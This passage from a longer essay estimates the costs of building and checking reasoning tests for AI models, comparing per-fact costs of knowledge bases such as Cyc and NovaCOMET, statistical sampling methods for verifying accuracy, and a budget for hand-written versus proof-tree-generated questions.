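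The paper sets out research problems and gives no prices, but the worked budget allows a rough estimate. If a tenth of the 1,000 questions need replacing each year, R is 100 × $54, or $5,400. The tester also has to run earlier models on the new questions to keep their scores comparable with those of later models. This costs another $2,400 per model if people grade the traces. A proof tree makes maintenance easier because it shows which questions depend on a fact that has changed.

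### What a stored fact costs

*How much is a triple?* (Paulheim, 2018) estimates that adding a statement to a knowledge base costs $2 to $6 if people enter it by hand and 1 to 15 cents if software extracts it from existing material. For Cyc, Paulheim divided a total development cost of about $120 million by 21 million assertions, which gives $5.71 each.

Most other projects had not published a total cost. In a summary in Wright (2018), *Great Innovative Idea*, Paulheim explains that the estimates for these projects draw on studies of how much work went into Wikipedia and how long software takes to write. He adds that different assumptions could give different results and invites readers to question the ones he made.

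The extraction prices cover the software but not the source material. DBpedia, for example, takes its facts mainly from the summary boxes on Wikipedia pages, which volunteers had already written. The estimates also don't show how many of the statements are correct or what it costs to keep them up to date. And they are averages, so they don't give the price of adding one more statement. A rule about when people can use machines probably takes more thought to write than a fact about someone's birthplace.

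Cyc's total is uncertain too. Lecture slides in the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give about 1,000 person-years of labour up to June 2017, which works out at $120,000 per person-year. But Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc as a 50-person project over four decades. Fifty people working from 1984 to 2017 would be 1,650 person-years, and at the same rate each assertion would cost more than $9.

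The slides also give the original plan, which was to write 250,000 rules in 350 person-years, or $168 per rule at $120,000 per person-year. The finished database has a much lower average cost of $5.71 per statement, perhaps because many of its 21 million statements are simple and software sped up their entry. The $168 figure may be a better guide for someone who has to write new rules for a test.

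Language models have made generating statements almost free. For *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) had two OpenAI models write about 2.2 million entries of everyday knowledge for $377. They put the cost of an earlier collection of about 1.2 million entries at $40,000.

The $377 does not include the cost of having crowd workers rate 20,000 entries for plausibility. Three people rated a sample of 200 entries, and their agreement was only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Having one person spend two minutes on every entry in the full set, at $60 an hour, would cost more than $4 million. An answer key needs statements that someone has good reason to trust, and those are still expensive to produce.

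### Checking only a sample

People can estimate the accuracy of a large collection of facts without checking all of it. In the usual procedure, described in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025), they label a small random batch of facts as right or wrong, then calculate the share that are right and the margin of error. They add batches and recalculate until the margin is narrow enough. A better way of calculating the margin lets them stop sooner, and it cut the cost of labelling by up to 47% when they needed high precision.

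For a simple random sample, the number of items needed is roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the share of items that are right, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The size of the collection hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample. If about 90% of the facts are right and a margin of five percentage points is acceptable, the sample size n is about 140, whether there are ten thousand facts or ten million.

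Some studies check far more than this. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (Martinelli, Marchesin and Silvello, 2026) tested software that matches terms in medical abstracts to entries in standard vocabularies such as UMLS. Experts checked 2,749 of its 11,184 links and found that 91.5% were right, with a margin of 4.7 points. By the formula, about 130 links chosen at random would give a similar margin. The study grouped links with the same wording, which saved about 29% of the experts' time over a random sample of the same size. But links with the same wording are often right or wrong together, so each extra one adds less information. So the 25% that the experts checked is a poor guide to how much of a test set people need to read.

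Grouping facts by subject is still useful when the checker has to look something up. Gao, Li and colleagues proposed this in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (2019) because checking several facts about one subject takes less time than checking the same number about different subjects. For example, a person who has opened a biography of Lincoln can confirm both his birthplace and his year of death there.

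Models can help choose which facts people check. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) used several models to predict which facts were right, then grouped the facts by the models' scores. People labelled a sample from each group. This method cut costs by 11% to 54%. Accuracy estimates based on the models' predictions alone were off by as much as 45%.

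A test maker may only need to know whether a set is good enough to release. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend *acceptance sampling* for this. The test maker decides in advance how many errors to tolerate in a sample, then checks the sample and accepts or rejects the whole batch. This can halve the number of items people have to check, since they don't have to estimate the exact error rate.

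### When reusing a knowledge base is cheaper

The worked budget offers a way to test Chaudhri and colleagues' idea of generating tests from a resource such as Cyc. Suppose a programmer spends 160 hours on a generator that turns proof trees into 1,000 questions using 100 rules. Two people review each rule for 15 minutes, then check every step in a random sample of 300 questions:

| Cost | Written by people | Generated from proof trees |
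|---|---|---|
| Writing questions, steps and facts | $30,000 | None |
| Building the generator | None | $9,600 |
| Reviewing the rules | None | $3,000 |
| Checking the steps | $24,000 | $7,200 |
| Total | $54,000 | $19,800 |

The sample has to consist of whole questions. Checking 300 separate steps would cost only $1,200, but if each question has six steps, a fault rate of just under 1% per step could still mean that nearly 6% of questions contain a fault.

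If the sample contains faults, the rest of the set probably contains more, and the sample doesn't show where they are. Many will share a cause, such as a bad rule or a misleading template. The programmer can correct the cause and generate the set again, but people then have to check a new sample.

The saving depends heavily on the 160 hours. Without the generator, the second method costs $10,200, which is $43,800 less than writing the questions by hand. That difference, enough to pay for about 730 hours of work, has to cover the generator, any fee for using the knowledge base and the time it takes to learn the system. Outsiders have found Cyc difficult to use, so a small test built with it could exceed that.

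Generation saves much more money on a larger test. Writing and checking 10,000 questions by hand would cost $540,000. Generating them from the same 100 rules would still cost about $19,800, because reviewing a sample of 300 is still enough. But a broader test needs more rules, and someone has to write any that the knowledge base lacks. At $168 each, another 100 rules would cost $16,800, plus $3,000 for review.

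A good knowledge base might also let a test use fewer questions. Chaudhri and colleagues suggest using it to find unusual cases and writing questions about those, instead of collecting many similar examples. Fewer questions would lower the cost of every later run.

Reuse removes most of the cost of writing reference steps and much of the cost of checking them. Replacement questions are also cheap, since the generator can produce them from the same rules. People still have to look for exceptions and awkward wording and keep the facts current. Free-form traces remain nearly as expensive to grade, because a model can take a route that isn't in the proof tree. The largest saving for each new model comes from using the proof tree to write probes with fixed answers, which a script can mark for almost nothing.
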